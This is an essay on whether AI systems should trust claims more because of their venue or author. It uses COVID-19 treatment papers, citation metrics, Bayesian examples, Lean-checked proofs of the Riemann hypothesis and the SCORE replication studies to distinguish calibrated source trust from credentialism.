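# Should AI Systems Trust a Claim More Because of Where It Was Published?

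## How AI systems come to judge sources

Many people now get information through AI systems that run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, rank documents and write. The claims these systems handle usually come with a source, such as a journal, a website, an institution or a named person. The source's name can change what a system shows its user and what it treats as true. Sometimes it should, since some sources are right more often than others. Philosophers, AI researchers and researchers who study scientific publishing have each worked on part of the problem of when a source's name should matter and how much.

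Suppose a user asks whether steroids help people in hospital with COVID-19, and the AI system has the medical literature up to the end of June 2020. It finds two documents that disagree. One is *Clinical evidence does not support corticosteroid treatment for 2019-nCoV lung injury*, a comment published in early February in The Lancet, one of the most famous medical journals. Russell and colleagues had looked at how patients fared on steroids in earlier outbreaks. According to a short NHS summary with the same title, they concluded that doctors should not use steroids for lung injury from the new virus outside a clinical trial.

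The other document is a preprint, a paper that its authors post publicly before or without a journal's review. *Effect of Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* (RECOVERY Collaborative Group, 2020) appeared on 22 June on medRxiv, a server for health research. It reports a trial across 176 hospital organisations in the United Kingdom, in which investigators randomly assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone, a steroid, and 4,321 to usual care. Among patients on ventilators, 29.0% of the dexamethasone group died within 28 days, compared with 40.7% of the usual-care group. Among those on oxygen without a ventilator, the figures were 21.5% and 25.0%. Patients who needed neither did not benefit and may have been harmed. The front page carries a notice against using the preprint to guide clinical practice.

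A system that judged by venue names alone would tell the user that steroids do not help, but the documents themselves give plenty of reason to conclude otherwise. The Lancet comment was written without any randomized trial of COVID-19 patients to draw on, and its advice left room for such a trial, which RECOVERY later provided. Within days The Lancet also printed a reply. According to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness's account, *On the use of corticosteroids for 2019-nCoV pneumonia* (2020), Shang and colleagues objected that doctors usually give steroids only to the critically ill, so more deaths among treated patients may reflect how sick they already were. The Lancet had thus published both sides. Author names don't settle much either, since J. Kenneth Baillie signed the Lancet comment and is also listed on the preprint, Horby, Lim and colleagues (2020). When the New England Journal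 of Medicine published the trial on 17 July, less than a month after the preprint, the paper's standing rose a great deal but its evidence hardly changed. The rate ratio for patients on oxygen, which compares deaths with and without the drug, moved from 0.80 to 0.82.

Journals and preprints can both spread bad data. In May 2020 The Lancet published a paper on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, purportedly based on data from 96,032 patients on six continents. Simpson recounts in *COVID-19 Retraction of articles from The Lancet and New England Journal* that the paper reported a 1.3-fold increase in deaths with the drug, and that the World Health Organization's trial paused recruitment to its hydroxychloroquine arm. The paper was retracted about two weeks later. Aronson (2020), in *When I Use a Word . . . Retraction*, noted that two British trials had stopped in the meantime, and that the reported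 effects might still be real, since nobody could now tell. Data from the same company also lay behind a preprint on ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. That preprint reported dramatically fewer deaths and, according to the news site MyJoyOnline, prompted wider use of the drug in several Latin American countries.

### What peer review and citation measures were made to indicate

Peer review is the assessment of a manuscript by outside experts before a journal decides whether to publish it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many medical journals follow, makes modest claims for it in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*. The committee says review gives a manuscript a fair hearing, helps editors decide what suits their journal and often improves the reporting, but calls the actual value of peer review "widely debated". Editors may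 overrule the reviewers, reject a paper for reasons unrelated to quality, or choose not to send a manuscript out for review at all. Some so-called predatory journals accept nearly everything for a fee and only claim to review it, so a paper described as "peer-reviewed" may have faced months of hard questioning or no review at all.

Some researchers object to treating the "peer-reviewed" label as a guarantee, even when the review was real. *Peer review is not a form of quality control* (2020), a blog post written between the hydroxychloroquine paper's publication and its retraction days later, lists notorious studies that had all passed review, including Andrew Wakefield's. Its author, who had published a few hundred peer-reviewed papers, held that whoever writes a paper is responsible for its quality, and that this responsibility never passes to the journal. That is a fair point about responsibility,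 but it leaves open whether reviewed papers are more often right, which readers need to know when deciding how far to trust one.

A preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, or at least the server does not vouch that it has. Authors post preprints because review is slow and they want colleagues to see the findings at once. Preprints do get some screening. Staff at medRxiv typically take two to four days to check a submission for plagiarism, unscientific content, ethical oversight, trial registration and material that could endanger patients or the public, but they do not judge whether the conclusions follow. "Preprint" also describes a stage of publication as much as a kind of paper, since the same manuscript can be a preprint in June and a journal article in July.

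Citation measures grew out of a tool for finding criticism of published papers. Eugene Garfield, who founded the main citation index, proposed in *Citation Indexes for Science* (1955) to list under every article the later articles that cited it, so that careful scholars could find the criticisms and stop repeating fraudulent or outdated data. Readers were meant to follow each citation to the later article. A paper's citation count is only the number of later works that refer to it, so a citation that refutes the paper adds as much as one that confirms it.

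The journal impact factor followed in the 1960s, when Garfield and Irving Sher needed a way to choose journals for the index. Total counts favoured big journals, so they divided by size:

impact factor for 2004 = (citations in 2004 to items from 2002 and 2003) ÷ (articles and reviews published in 2002 and 2003)

The Lancet's impact factor was 22,147 citations ÷ 1,020 articles, or 21.7. As Garfield observed in *The History and Meaning of the Journal Impact Factor*, a fifth of articles may collect four fifths of the citations, so this average is a poor estimate for any single paper. Comments and letters are also left out of the article count, although citations to them are included in the citation count. A much-cited comment like the one on steroids therefore raises its journal's impact factor without counting as one of its papers, and even citations that dispute it add to the total.

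*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) tests two reasons for treating these numbers as marks of quality. A selective journal might weed out weak work, and citations might pool the judgment of many readers. Both ideas are plausible, but citation counts also vary with the length of a paper's title, the size of its author's social network and how fashionable the topic is. The ICMJE says that people widely misuse the impact factor as a proxy for quality. Garfield granted that evaluators would ideally read each article, but defended the shortcut on the ground that most people don't have time. Lack of time is a weaker reason for a language model, which can read a paper in seconds, though reading a paper is not the same as checking it.

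The h-index moves from journals to people. A scientist has index h if h of their papers have at least h citations each, and the rest have no more than h. Someone with five papers cited 50, 20, 6, 4 and 1 times has an h-index of 4. Jorge Hirsch, a physicist, devised it to compare researchers competing for posts and grants, and Hirsch, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, attached several warnings. A single number is only a rough approximation. Fields differ: the highest value he found in physics was 110, against 191 in the life sciences. Scientists outside the mainstream will score lower than those on popular topics. (A later variant, the h5-index, applies the same count to a venue's papers from the last five years.)

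Fifteen years after proposing the h-index, Hirsch had turned against it. In *Superconductivity, What the H?* (2020), he wrote that the index can "fail spectacularly", because a student who hears something from a professor with a high score will not ask whether it is true. Hirsch has a stake in this, since he has spent thirty years defending a theory of superconductivity that most physicists in the field reject, and he concedes that he may be wrong. His worry about the student does not depend on whether his theory is right. The student is treating a measure built to help committees choose among applicants as a reason to believe a claim about physics.

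### Where a source can affect a model's answer

A language model first encounters sources in its training text, where it learns which words tend to appear together by predicting the next piece of text. Some venue names appear near "prestigious" and "landmark", while "preprint" appears near "not yet peer-reviewed". Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* that models pick up the public reputation of organisations this way, along with facts about them, and that this reputation then influences what the models select. No engineer has to write a rule for it. But the model learns how people write about a venue, which can differ from how often the venue's papers turn out to be right. Training text also goes out of date. Before the RECOVERY trial, many treatment guidelines described steroids for COVID-19 as "contraindicated" or "not recommended",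 and a model whose training text ended in May 2020 would have learned that as the settled view.

Retrieval also affects which sources a system uses. In this step, the system searches the web or a database and adds some of the results to the text the model reads before answering. The search tool's index and ranking rules determine which documents are included. If the tool covers only journals, the dexamethasone preprint never appears. If it ranks by citations, a week-old preprint appears below a four-month-old comment that has had more time to be cited. Google Scholar indexes medRxiv, so a system that uses it has a chance of finding both. From outside, a retrieval failure looks the same as a model favoring The Lancet, even though the model never had both documents to compare. Retraining the model would not fix this, because it cannot restore a document that the search left out.

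In the last step, the model ranks what it has read or decides whether to believe it. Older search engines returned a list and left the judging to the reader. An AI system that recommends papers scores the candidates itself, picks one or more and writes out reasons for the choice, as Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*. Jinadu and colleagues divide what the model sees of each paper into content, which is the title and abstract, and authority metadata, which is the authors with their h-indices and institutions, the venue and the citation count. If changing only the metadata changes the choice, they call that authority bias.

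Their definition suits the task they set, where the user asks for the paper that best addresses a query and doesn't mention prestige, but it is too strict for judging whether a claim is true. An abstract doesn't contain all the evidence that bears on a finding, and the venue might supply some of what is missing. A model could therefore be reasoning well when it gives slightly more weight to the better venue, and could be losing useful information if it never does.

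### What trusting a source can mean

People say that a system "trusts" a source when it does any of four things, but doing one doesn't mean doing the others. It may *cite* the source by naming it in the answer. This commits it to very little, since a good answer about hydroxychloroquine might cite the retracted Lancet paper to warn the user off it. The system may *recommend* the source as worth reading ahead of others. Someone who wants to know why doctors held back from steroids early in 2020 should read Russell and colleagues, whether or not their advice held up. The system may *believe* the source's claims, which for a language model means, in practice, giving them a high probability of being true or answering as though they were. Or it may *defer*, adopting the source's judgment in place of its own assessment of the evidence.

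Deference to a source shows only when the source conflicts with the system's own reading of the evidence. A system that reads the RECOVERY preprint, finds the trial convincing and says that dexamethasone saves lives believes the preprint without deferring to anyone. If it finds the trial convincing but still answers "no" because of the comment in The Lancet, it defers. Deferring can be sensible for someone with good reason to doubt their own reading, such as a patient consulting a specialist. A model may also recommend papers from famous journals without believing them more readily, so the two habits need separate tests.

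### Calibrated source trust and credentialism

Whether an AI system should trust a claim more because of where it was published depends on how much more. *Calibrated source trust* means letting a source's identity change one's confidence by as much as its record warrants, given the other available evidence. "Calibrated" comes from forecasting, where a forecaster is calibrated if the claims they give a 70% chance turn out true about 70% of the time. *Credentialism* means letting prestige or credentials change one's confidence by more than they warrant. The opposite error is to disregard a source's good record, as a system would if it treated every venue alike in the name of fairness.

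The phrase "given everything else one can see" is important in that definition because how much a journal's name adds depends on what else a system can check. A system that had only the two titles and venues might reasonably have leaned toward The Lancet on steroids. Once it had read both documents, it could see that one reported a randomized trial of 6,425 patients and the other argued from earlier outbreaks, so the journal's name added much less. The hydroxychloroquine paper was harder to judge because readers could not inspect the patient records. Anyone who believed it was taking somebody's word, partly The Lancet's. How much trust the journal deserved depends on how often its papers hold up when others test them.

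## What a source's name can tell you

Bayes' rule turns a record of that kind into a degree of confidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A claim with a 60% chance of being true has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. When new evidence comes in:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

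P stands for probability, and the upright bar means "given that". A cough is evidence of a cold because people with colds cough more than people without them. If both groups coughed equally often, the ratio would be 1 and a doctor couldn't use a cough to judge whether a patient had a cold.

The same formula applies to a source's name. Publication in The Lancet counts in favour of a claim if true claims are more likely than false ones to be published there. A journal that published true and false claims at the same rate would have a ratio of 1, however famous it was. A bus company's notice that the 8.15 isn't running has a very high ratio, because the company almost never posts one when the bus is running.

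The same notation makes the definitions of calibrated source trust and credentialism exact. Call the source s and the visible content c, meaning whatever the reader can see of the document and has understood. A system has calibrated source trust if

stated confidence = P(claim true | s, c)

where the right-hand side is an observed frequency: among claims from that source with content like this, the share that turn out true. Now keep the content and swap the source for another one, s′. Confidence should change by

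warranted effect of the source = P(claim true | s, c) − P(claim true | s′, c)

Credentialism is an effect larger than the warranted one. No two papers have exactly the same content, so anyone measuring these frequencies has to group similar papers, and people can reasonably disagree about how. The warranted effect also depends on the reader, because c includes only what the reader has understood.

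### Two journals and readers of different skill

The better an AI system can judge a study by reading it, the less the journal's name should affect its trust in the study. In an invented example, journals A and B each publish 300 studies, some strong and some weak. A study replicates if a new test, usually with new data, finds the same result. Strong studies replicate 75% of the time and weak ones 30%, whichever journal they are in. The journals differ only in their share of strong studies, which is two-thirds in A and one-third in B.

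Journal A therefore has 200 strong studies, of which 150 replicate, and 100 weak ones, of which 30 replicate. In total, 180 of its 300 studies replicate, or 60%. Journal B has 100 strong studies, of which 75 replicate, and 200 weak ones, of which 60 replicate, so 135 of its 300 studies replicate, or 45%. A reader who knows only the journal should give a finding a 60% chance of replicating if it appeared in A and a 45% chance if it appeared in B, a gap of 15 points.

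Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Across both journals, 315 studies replicate and 285 don't, so before we see the journal's name, the odds that a study replicates are 315/285 = 1.105. Journal A published 180 of the 315 that replicate and 120 of the 285 that don't, so the name "A" has a likelihood ratio of (180/315) / (120/285) = 1.357. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

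The next reader can tell strong studies from weak ones perfectly, and gives every strong study 75% and every weak one 30%. The journal's name adds nothing for this reader, because Journal A's better record came entirely from its larger share of strong studies, which the reader can already identify.

Most readers fall somewhere in between. Suppose a reader judges strength correctly 80% of the time, for strong and weak studies alike. In A, 160 of the 200 strong studies and 20 of the 100 weak ones look strong to this reader. Of these 180, 126 replicate (120 strong and 6 weak), which is 70%. In B, 80 strong studies and 40 weak ones look strong, and 72 of these 120 replicate (60 strong and 12 weak), which is 60%. So the reader should be 10 percentage points more confident that a strong-looking study will replicate if it is in A, because a strong-looking study in B is more likely to be a weak one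 that the reader has misjudged.

| How often the reader judges strength correctly | Strong-looking study in A | Strong-looking study in B | Warranted gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (guessing) | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| 70% | 67% | 54% | 13 points |
| 80% | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 73% | 67% | 6 points |
| 95% | 74% | 71% | 3 points |
| 100% | 75% | 75% | 0 points |

The gap closes slowly at first. A reader who is right 70% of the time does much better than guessing, but should still count the journal's name for 13 of the original 15 points. Even so, a reader needs only fairly modest skill for the content to matter more than the name. A reader who is right 80% of the time should give a weak-looking study 45% trust if it appeared in A and 35% if it appeared in B. Looking strong therefore adds 25 points within either journal, so a strong-looking study in B deserves more trust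 than a weak-looking one in A.

Credentialism in this example can come from a simple mistake. Suppose the perfect reader correctly judges that a study is strong, then also applies the likelihood ratio for its source, which is 1.357 for "A". The reader arrives at 80% for a strong study in A and 69% for one in B, when both should be 75%. Each number the reader used was right, but the ratios hold only for someone who has not yet looked at the study.

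A reader can also go wrong by ignoring the journal. Of the 300 strong-looking studies that the 80% reader finds across both journals, 198 replicate, or 66%. A reader who gave each study a 66% chance of replicating would be right on average, but 4 points too low for A's studies and 6 points too high for B's. The definition therefore requires stated confidence to match the frequency within each source, which is stricter than matching it overall.

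### When argument screens off authority

The perfect reader is a case of what probability theorists call screening off, in which knowing one fact makes another irrelevant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, applied the idea to experts in the essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In his example, a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. The listener gives the geologist's claim a 90% chance of being true and the boy's 10%, which is sensible when the listener has only their assertions to go on. Then both present full technical arguments that are equally good, with references that check out. Yudkowsky argues that the geologist should now keep a minor advantage at best.

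A speaker's credentials add little once a listener fully knows the argument for a claim, but a listener who knows only the credentials can still learn a lot from the argument. Suppose one speaker gives a careful argument about physics, another gives a poor one, and the listener then learns that they have the same credentials. The first speaker's claim is still far more believable.

The essay explains this asymmetry with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should give "slippery" a 9% chance. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and should still say 90% on learning that it is also night. Night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler, so it has nothing to add once the sprinkler's state is known. Yudkowsky draws experts the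 same way:

truth of the claim → arguments and evidence → expert's belief

True claims tend to have good evidence behind them, and experts respond to that evidence. An expert's belief is a sign that the evidence exists, and the evidence is a sign that the claim is true. A listener who can see the middle of the chain no longer needs to infer it from the end:

P(claim true | argument, expert) = P(claim true | argument)

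Among claims with the same argument, the expert's name has a likelihood ratio of 1, so learning the name doesn't change the odds that a claim is true. For a paper, the journal's decision to publish plays the same role as the expert's belief.

The equation holds only if the listener sees all the evidence and reads it correctly, and Yudkowsky grants that neither condition is ever fully met. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that never comes up in the argument. Judging one step of an argument may also require intuitions that take thirty years to build. Yudkowsky would therefore believe a statement slightly more if it came from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a standard work on probability, than if it came from himself. But the advantage is small, and Yudkowsky had found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books that remained an error despite Jaynes's authority.

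I think the concession is larger than the essay makes it sound, at least for published research. The middle of the chain runs together two things, as a commenter on the essay pointed out: the evidence that convinced the expert and the argument that the expert passed on. Separating them gives a chain with a branch:

truth of the claim → all the evidence → journal's decision

all the evidence → what the paper shows → what the reader understands

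A journal's decision can carry information about a paper that even a skilled reader can't get from the text. Suppose a referee asks for an extra analysis, finds that the result survives it, and recommends publication, but the analysis never appears in the paper. The decision to publish then reflects evidence the reader can't see, and a rejection can do the same. Only measurement can show how much information of this kind a real journal's decisions carry.

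Readers also misjudge their own skill. In the two-journal example, a reader who is right 80% of the time but believes the figure is 95% will give the journal's name 3 points when they should give it 10. People often misjudge whether they have followed a technical argument outside their field, and a persuasive bad argument does the most harm to readers who think they can't be fooled. A language model can summarise a paper fluently and still miss the flaw in it, so a fluent summary is weak evidence that the model has understood the paper. Before a system discounts a source's name because it has read the evidence, someone should find out how often it reads such evidence correctly.

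### Hidden data and fraud

A reader may understand a paper and still be unable to tell whether its data exist, as with the hydroxychloroquine paper in The Lancet.

By Bayes' rule, even a small risk of fraud can make a report much weaker evidence. Suppose, in another invented case, that a trial reports a result that a working drug would nearly always produce. An honest trial of a useless drug would produce it by luck once in 1,000 times. Ignoring fraud, the report has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. But if somebody makes the result up in 2% of trials of useless drugs, the chance of seeing this report when the drug is useless rises from 0.001 to about 0.021, and the ratio falls to about 48.

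Stronger numbers in the paper would hardly help, because somebody who invents data can invent very convincing data. Even if luck could produce the result only once in a million trials, the ratio would stay just under 50, since 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. But if the trial came from a source where fabrication happens in only 0.1% of such cases, the ratio for the original report would be about 500, and the same report would deserve roughly ten times as much weight.

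This is the best argument for letting a source's name count even with a reader who misses nothing on the page. But it applies only to how often the source lets made-up data through, and prestige may be a poor guide to that. A little-known journal that requires authors to post patient-level data could do better than a famous one that doesn't. Fabricators may also prefer famous journals because the reward for getting in is greater. Open data also make the name less necessary, because readers can look for signs of fabrication themselves.

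An AI system faces another form of this problem because the source's name is often just more text, and a web page can carry the name of a journal that never published it. Some pages falsely claim to be from The Lancet, so seeing that claim on a page has a lower likelihood ratio than finding the paper on the journal's own site.

### Counting one fact three times

A paper usually has several signs of prestige at once, such as a well-known venue, a high citation count and a famous author. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for these three signs is correct only if each sign is independent of the others among true claims, and also among false ones.

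Suppose that in the two-journal example everyone reads journal A and few people read B. Papers in A then collect many citations, and their authors become famous, because people see the papers. "In A", "highly cited" and "by a famous author" all describe the same fact, and each has a ratio of 1.357 when taken alone. A system that multiplies all three gets 1.105 × 1.357 × 1.357 × 1.357 = 2.76, or 73%, when the right answer is still 60%. That is almost as much confidence as it should have in a study known to be strong, even though it hasn't read this one.

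Probability theory has a standard correction. The venue gets its full ratio. The citation count then gets the ratio it has *among papers in that venue*:

P(venue, citations | true) = P(venue | true) × P(citations | venue, true)

with the same expression for false claims underneath. If highly cited papers in A are no more likely to replicate than the rest of A's papers, the second ratio is 1 and the citations add nothing. If they are more likely to, the citations add something, though usually less than they would alone.

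The authority metadata that Jinadu and colleagues varied lists citation counts and h-indices separately, although both are based on citations. Institutions and venues overlap less directly, for instance if editors favor papers from well-known universities. A model given such a list may have only one or two independent pieces of evidence, even though the list appears to contain several.

A reader can also double count by crediting both a source and the content it selected for. If a journal accepts a trial because it is large and randomized, a reader who credits the trial for its size and randomization has already counted much of the evidence that acceptance provides. The perfect reader who arrived at 80% for a strong study in A double counted in this way.

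### The Riemann hypothesis as the limiting case

In mathematics, the visible evidence can in principle settle a question completely. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Many people have claimed to prove it, and mathematicians have used the claimants' names to decide which claims were worth reading.

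The Aperiodical (2018), a mathematics site, frankly described how its writers reacted to two claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. When the BBC reported that Opeyemi Enoch had proved it, they immediately answered "no, he hasn't". When Sir Michael Atiyah made the same claim, they said "well, let's see". Enoch had gone to BBC News before going to other mathematicians, as cranks tend to. Using the source as a filter was reasonable, because checking a proof takes a long time and most such proofs are wrong. But Atiyah's medals made his claim look better than it was. Popular Science's *A British mathematician thinks he’s cracked a secret worth a million bucks* noted that he held the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, but that several of his recent proofs had not survived scrutiny. His recent record was more relevant than his medals, and the hypothesis stayed open for another eight years.

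Two more claims appeared on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a proof found with the company's model Claude, one day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that there was no paper, only a four-page note on Alpöge's own website and a huge archive of computer code. The other was a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written over twelve years without AI. *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the draft, and that another Stanford mathematician had been reading it closely for months.

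Anyone who went by names alone might have preferred the second. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. The chapter that should reach the conclusion was only a placeholder. Vakil had not guaranteed that the approach was correct, so a system that took his post as an endorsement would have misread it. Alpöge's proof turned out to be correct, which took about a day to establish.

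The difference was the form of the evidence. Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small program called the kernel does the checking, so nobody has to read the 17 million lines, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote them.

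Even a slightly imperfect check like that can make the author's name irrelevant. Suppose a famous mathematician's claimed proof has a 1 in 100 chance of being right, an unknown's has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the check passes every correct proof but only one in a billion wrong ones. If both proofs pass, the chance of error is about 1 in 10 million for the famous mathematician's and 1 in 100,000 for the unknown's. The famous mathematician's odds are still about a hundred times better, so the check has not strictly screened off the name, but both chances of error are now too small to matter. With ordinary evidence, which is far weaker, the difference between the two names would still matter.

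Readers mainly still need to check that the formal statement is the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean lets a, b and c be zero. Lean accepts that version as a well-formed statement, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no valid proof of it could exist. Mistakes that produce a true but easier theorem are more dangerous, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem passes every check on its logic.

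The label "checked in Lean" can mislead in the same way as "peer-reviewed". In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290 cases with code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. A system that trusted a paper more because it came with Lean code, without checking what the code proved, would be trusting a credential.

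For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal statement was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after Alpöge's proof, notes that the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully. Loeffler and Stoll had reported it in a journal sixteen months earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have adjusted the definition to suit the proof. Two separate tools then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched Mathlib's statement exactly.

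Most people cannot read Lean definitions, so here they again have to trust a source, Mathlib's experts, to have translated the hypothesis correctly. That trust is sensible because the statement is short and many specialists have looked at it. It would be less sensible for another recent result, the formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. According to the Xena blog, the statement of that result depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones.

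The remaining checks are that the code compiles, that it assumes nothing unproved along the way, and that the kernel is sound. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files on university servers and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently of Lean's own, accepted everything the theorems rely on. Rubinstein posted the scripts so others could repeat the work. Five days after the original, a team including Anthropic staff posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed the same checks and makes them much easier to repeat.

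The extra kernels guard against a bug in any one of them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI models became very good at looking for them. Breitner also built a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. A bug in one kernel will probably not be present in another that different people wrote, so agreement among several such programs is much stronger evidence than agreement among several news stories that all repeat one announcement. But the kernels share one input, the formal statement, and if that were wrong, all of them would accept the proof anyway.

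In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers of mathematics Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. Two days after the release, Maier observed that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole proof. De Toffoli and Duede's objection is a serious one about what mathematicians want from a proof, but it gives no reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true. It does affect other questions a user might ask an AI system, such as whether the proof's method will work on a related problem, which no kernel has checked. Until someone can explain the method, the opinion of a number theorist who has spent weeks with the code deserves considerable weight.

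## Do prestigious journals publish more reliable findings?

Most research claims can't be checked by a computer the way a proof written in Lean can. To find out whether an experiment discovered something real, somebody usually has to run it again. When researchers compared the results of repeated psychology studies with the impact factors of the journals that published the originals, findings from higher-impact journals did not hold up more often than others, and may have held up less often. But the comparison includes very few papers from the most famous journals, and it doesn't show whether a journal's name helps a reader who can already see how plausible a claim is.

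### Three ways to check a finding

A finding can be reliable in several senses. Suppose a survey of 2,000 workers finds that people who sleep less earn less. The finding is *reproducible* if the same analysis of the same data gives the same numbers. It is *robust* if other reasonable analyses of those data, such as one that leaves out night-shift workers, give a similar result. It is *replicable* if the result appears again in a new survey. Reproducibility tests catch typing errors and coding mistakes, robustness tests catch results that depend on one analyst's choices, and replications can also catch flukes in the original sample.

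SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) studied all three. It began in 2019 with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part and drew claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals.

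Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 of these papers. Even after emailing the authors, they obtained data for only 146, or 24.3%. They assessed 145 papers, including some for which they rebuilt the dataset from public sources. Of these, 52.6% reproduced exactly and 72.1% at least approximately, which for most numbers meant within 15% of the original. The share that reproduced at least approximately was 88.1% when authors had shared both data and code, but 38.1% when the team had to rebuild the dataset.

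If papers without data count as failures, the overall rate drops from 72% to 17.5%. Many of those papers may be accurate, but readers can't check them, just as they couldn't check the hydroxychloroquine paper.

To test robustness, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. The Center for Open Science reports that 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no clear effect and 2% found the opposite. Only 34% came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect size.

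### About half of SCORE's findings replicated

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's replications. The organisers randomly drew 3,900 papers, balanced across journals and years, and made 1,500 of them eligible. Research teams then took on studies they had the skills and money to repeat, and completed replications of 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals.

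The teams used the original materials where they could. Independent reviewers, and one of the original authors if any agreed, criticised each plan before the work started. The teams then registered the plan publicly. They also aimed for high *statistical power*, which is the chance that a study detects a real effect. The median replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect as large as the original.

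On the main measure, a replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. "Statistically significant" means that a result at least this strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. By that measure, 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%) replicated. Because some papers contributed many claims, Tyner and colleagues also counted each paper once, so a paper with two of its three claims replicated counted as two-thirds of a success. This gave 80.8 successes in 164 papers, or 49.3%. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

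The replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen criteria for success. The highest figure comes from pooling the original and new data and testing whether the combined result is still significant, which favours success because every original result was positive. The lowest comes from checking whether the original effect lies inside the replication's margin of error, so a replication can fail by finding a larger effect. A claim that 60% of a journal's findings replicate is therefore incomplete without the criterion used.

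Earlier projects had found similar figures. One of them, by Camerer and colleagues, repeated social science experiments from Nature and Science, two of the most prestigious journals. Across these earlier projects, according to Tyner and colleagues, about half of well-powered replications succeeded, with effects about half as large as the original ones.

Success rates in SCORE ranged from 42.5% of papers in economics to 63.1% in education, but education had only 13 papers, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The main article doesn't give rates by journal or by journal prestige. Tyner and colleagues note that they sampled relatively prominent journals, and that success rates might have been higher or lower in less prominent ones.

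SCORE replicated 164 papers from 54 journals, or about three per journal, so replication rates for single journals would not have been much use. The invented journals A and B in the previous section had replication rates of 60% and 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, researchers would need about 170 papers from each side, or 340 in total, roughly twice as many as SCORE replicated. If they split SCORE's papers into a more prestigious half and a less prestigious half, they would miss a real 15-point gap about half the time.

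### A journal's rules may matter more than its fame

The reproducibility study did find differences between journals, and these corresponded to the journals' policies on sharing data and code. Miske and colleagues could get the data for 16.0% of papers in journals with no such policy, and for 66.2% to 100% of papers in journals that required authors to share data, with or without code. Among the papers they could test, 40.3% reproduced exactly if the journal had no policy, compared with 65.0% to 71.9% if it had one.

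The rules may not have caused all of that difference. Economists and political scientists may already have had more careful habits, and 77.8% of the economics and political science journals in the sample had at least one such policy in 2018, compared with 6.8% of the others. Miske and colleagues call the evidence on exact reproducibility only suggestive. But for an AI system deciding how far to trust a paper, the cause matters less than whether the pattern persists. A data-sharing rule is also easy to look up, and it is much more clearly connected to errors than a journal's fame is.

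A good record on reproducibility doesn't guarantee a good record on replication, because a result can be reported accurately and still be a fluke. According to *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, another SCORE paper, economics had nearly the highest reproducibility rate of any field, at 70%, and the lowest replication rate, at 43%. Education had the highest replication rate, 63%, and the lowest reproducibility rate, 25%. The samples are small, but the paper also found that the three kinds of reliability were only loosely related across individual claims, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.30.

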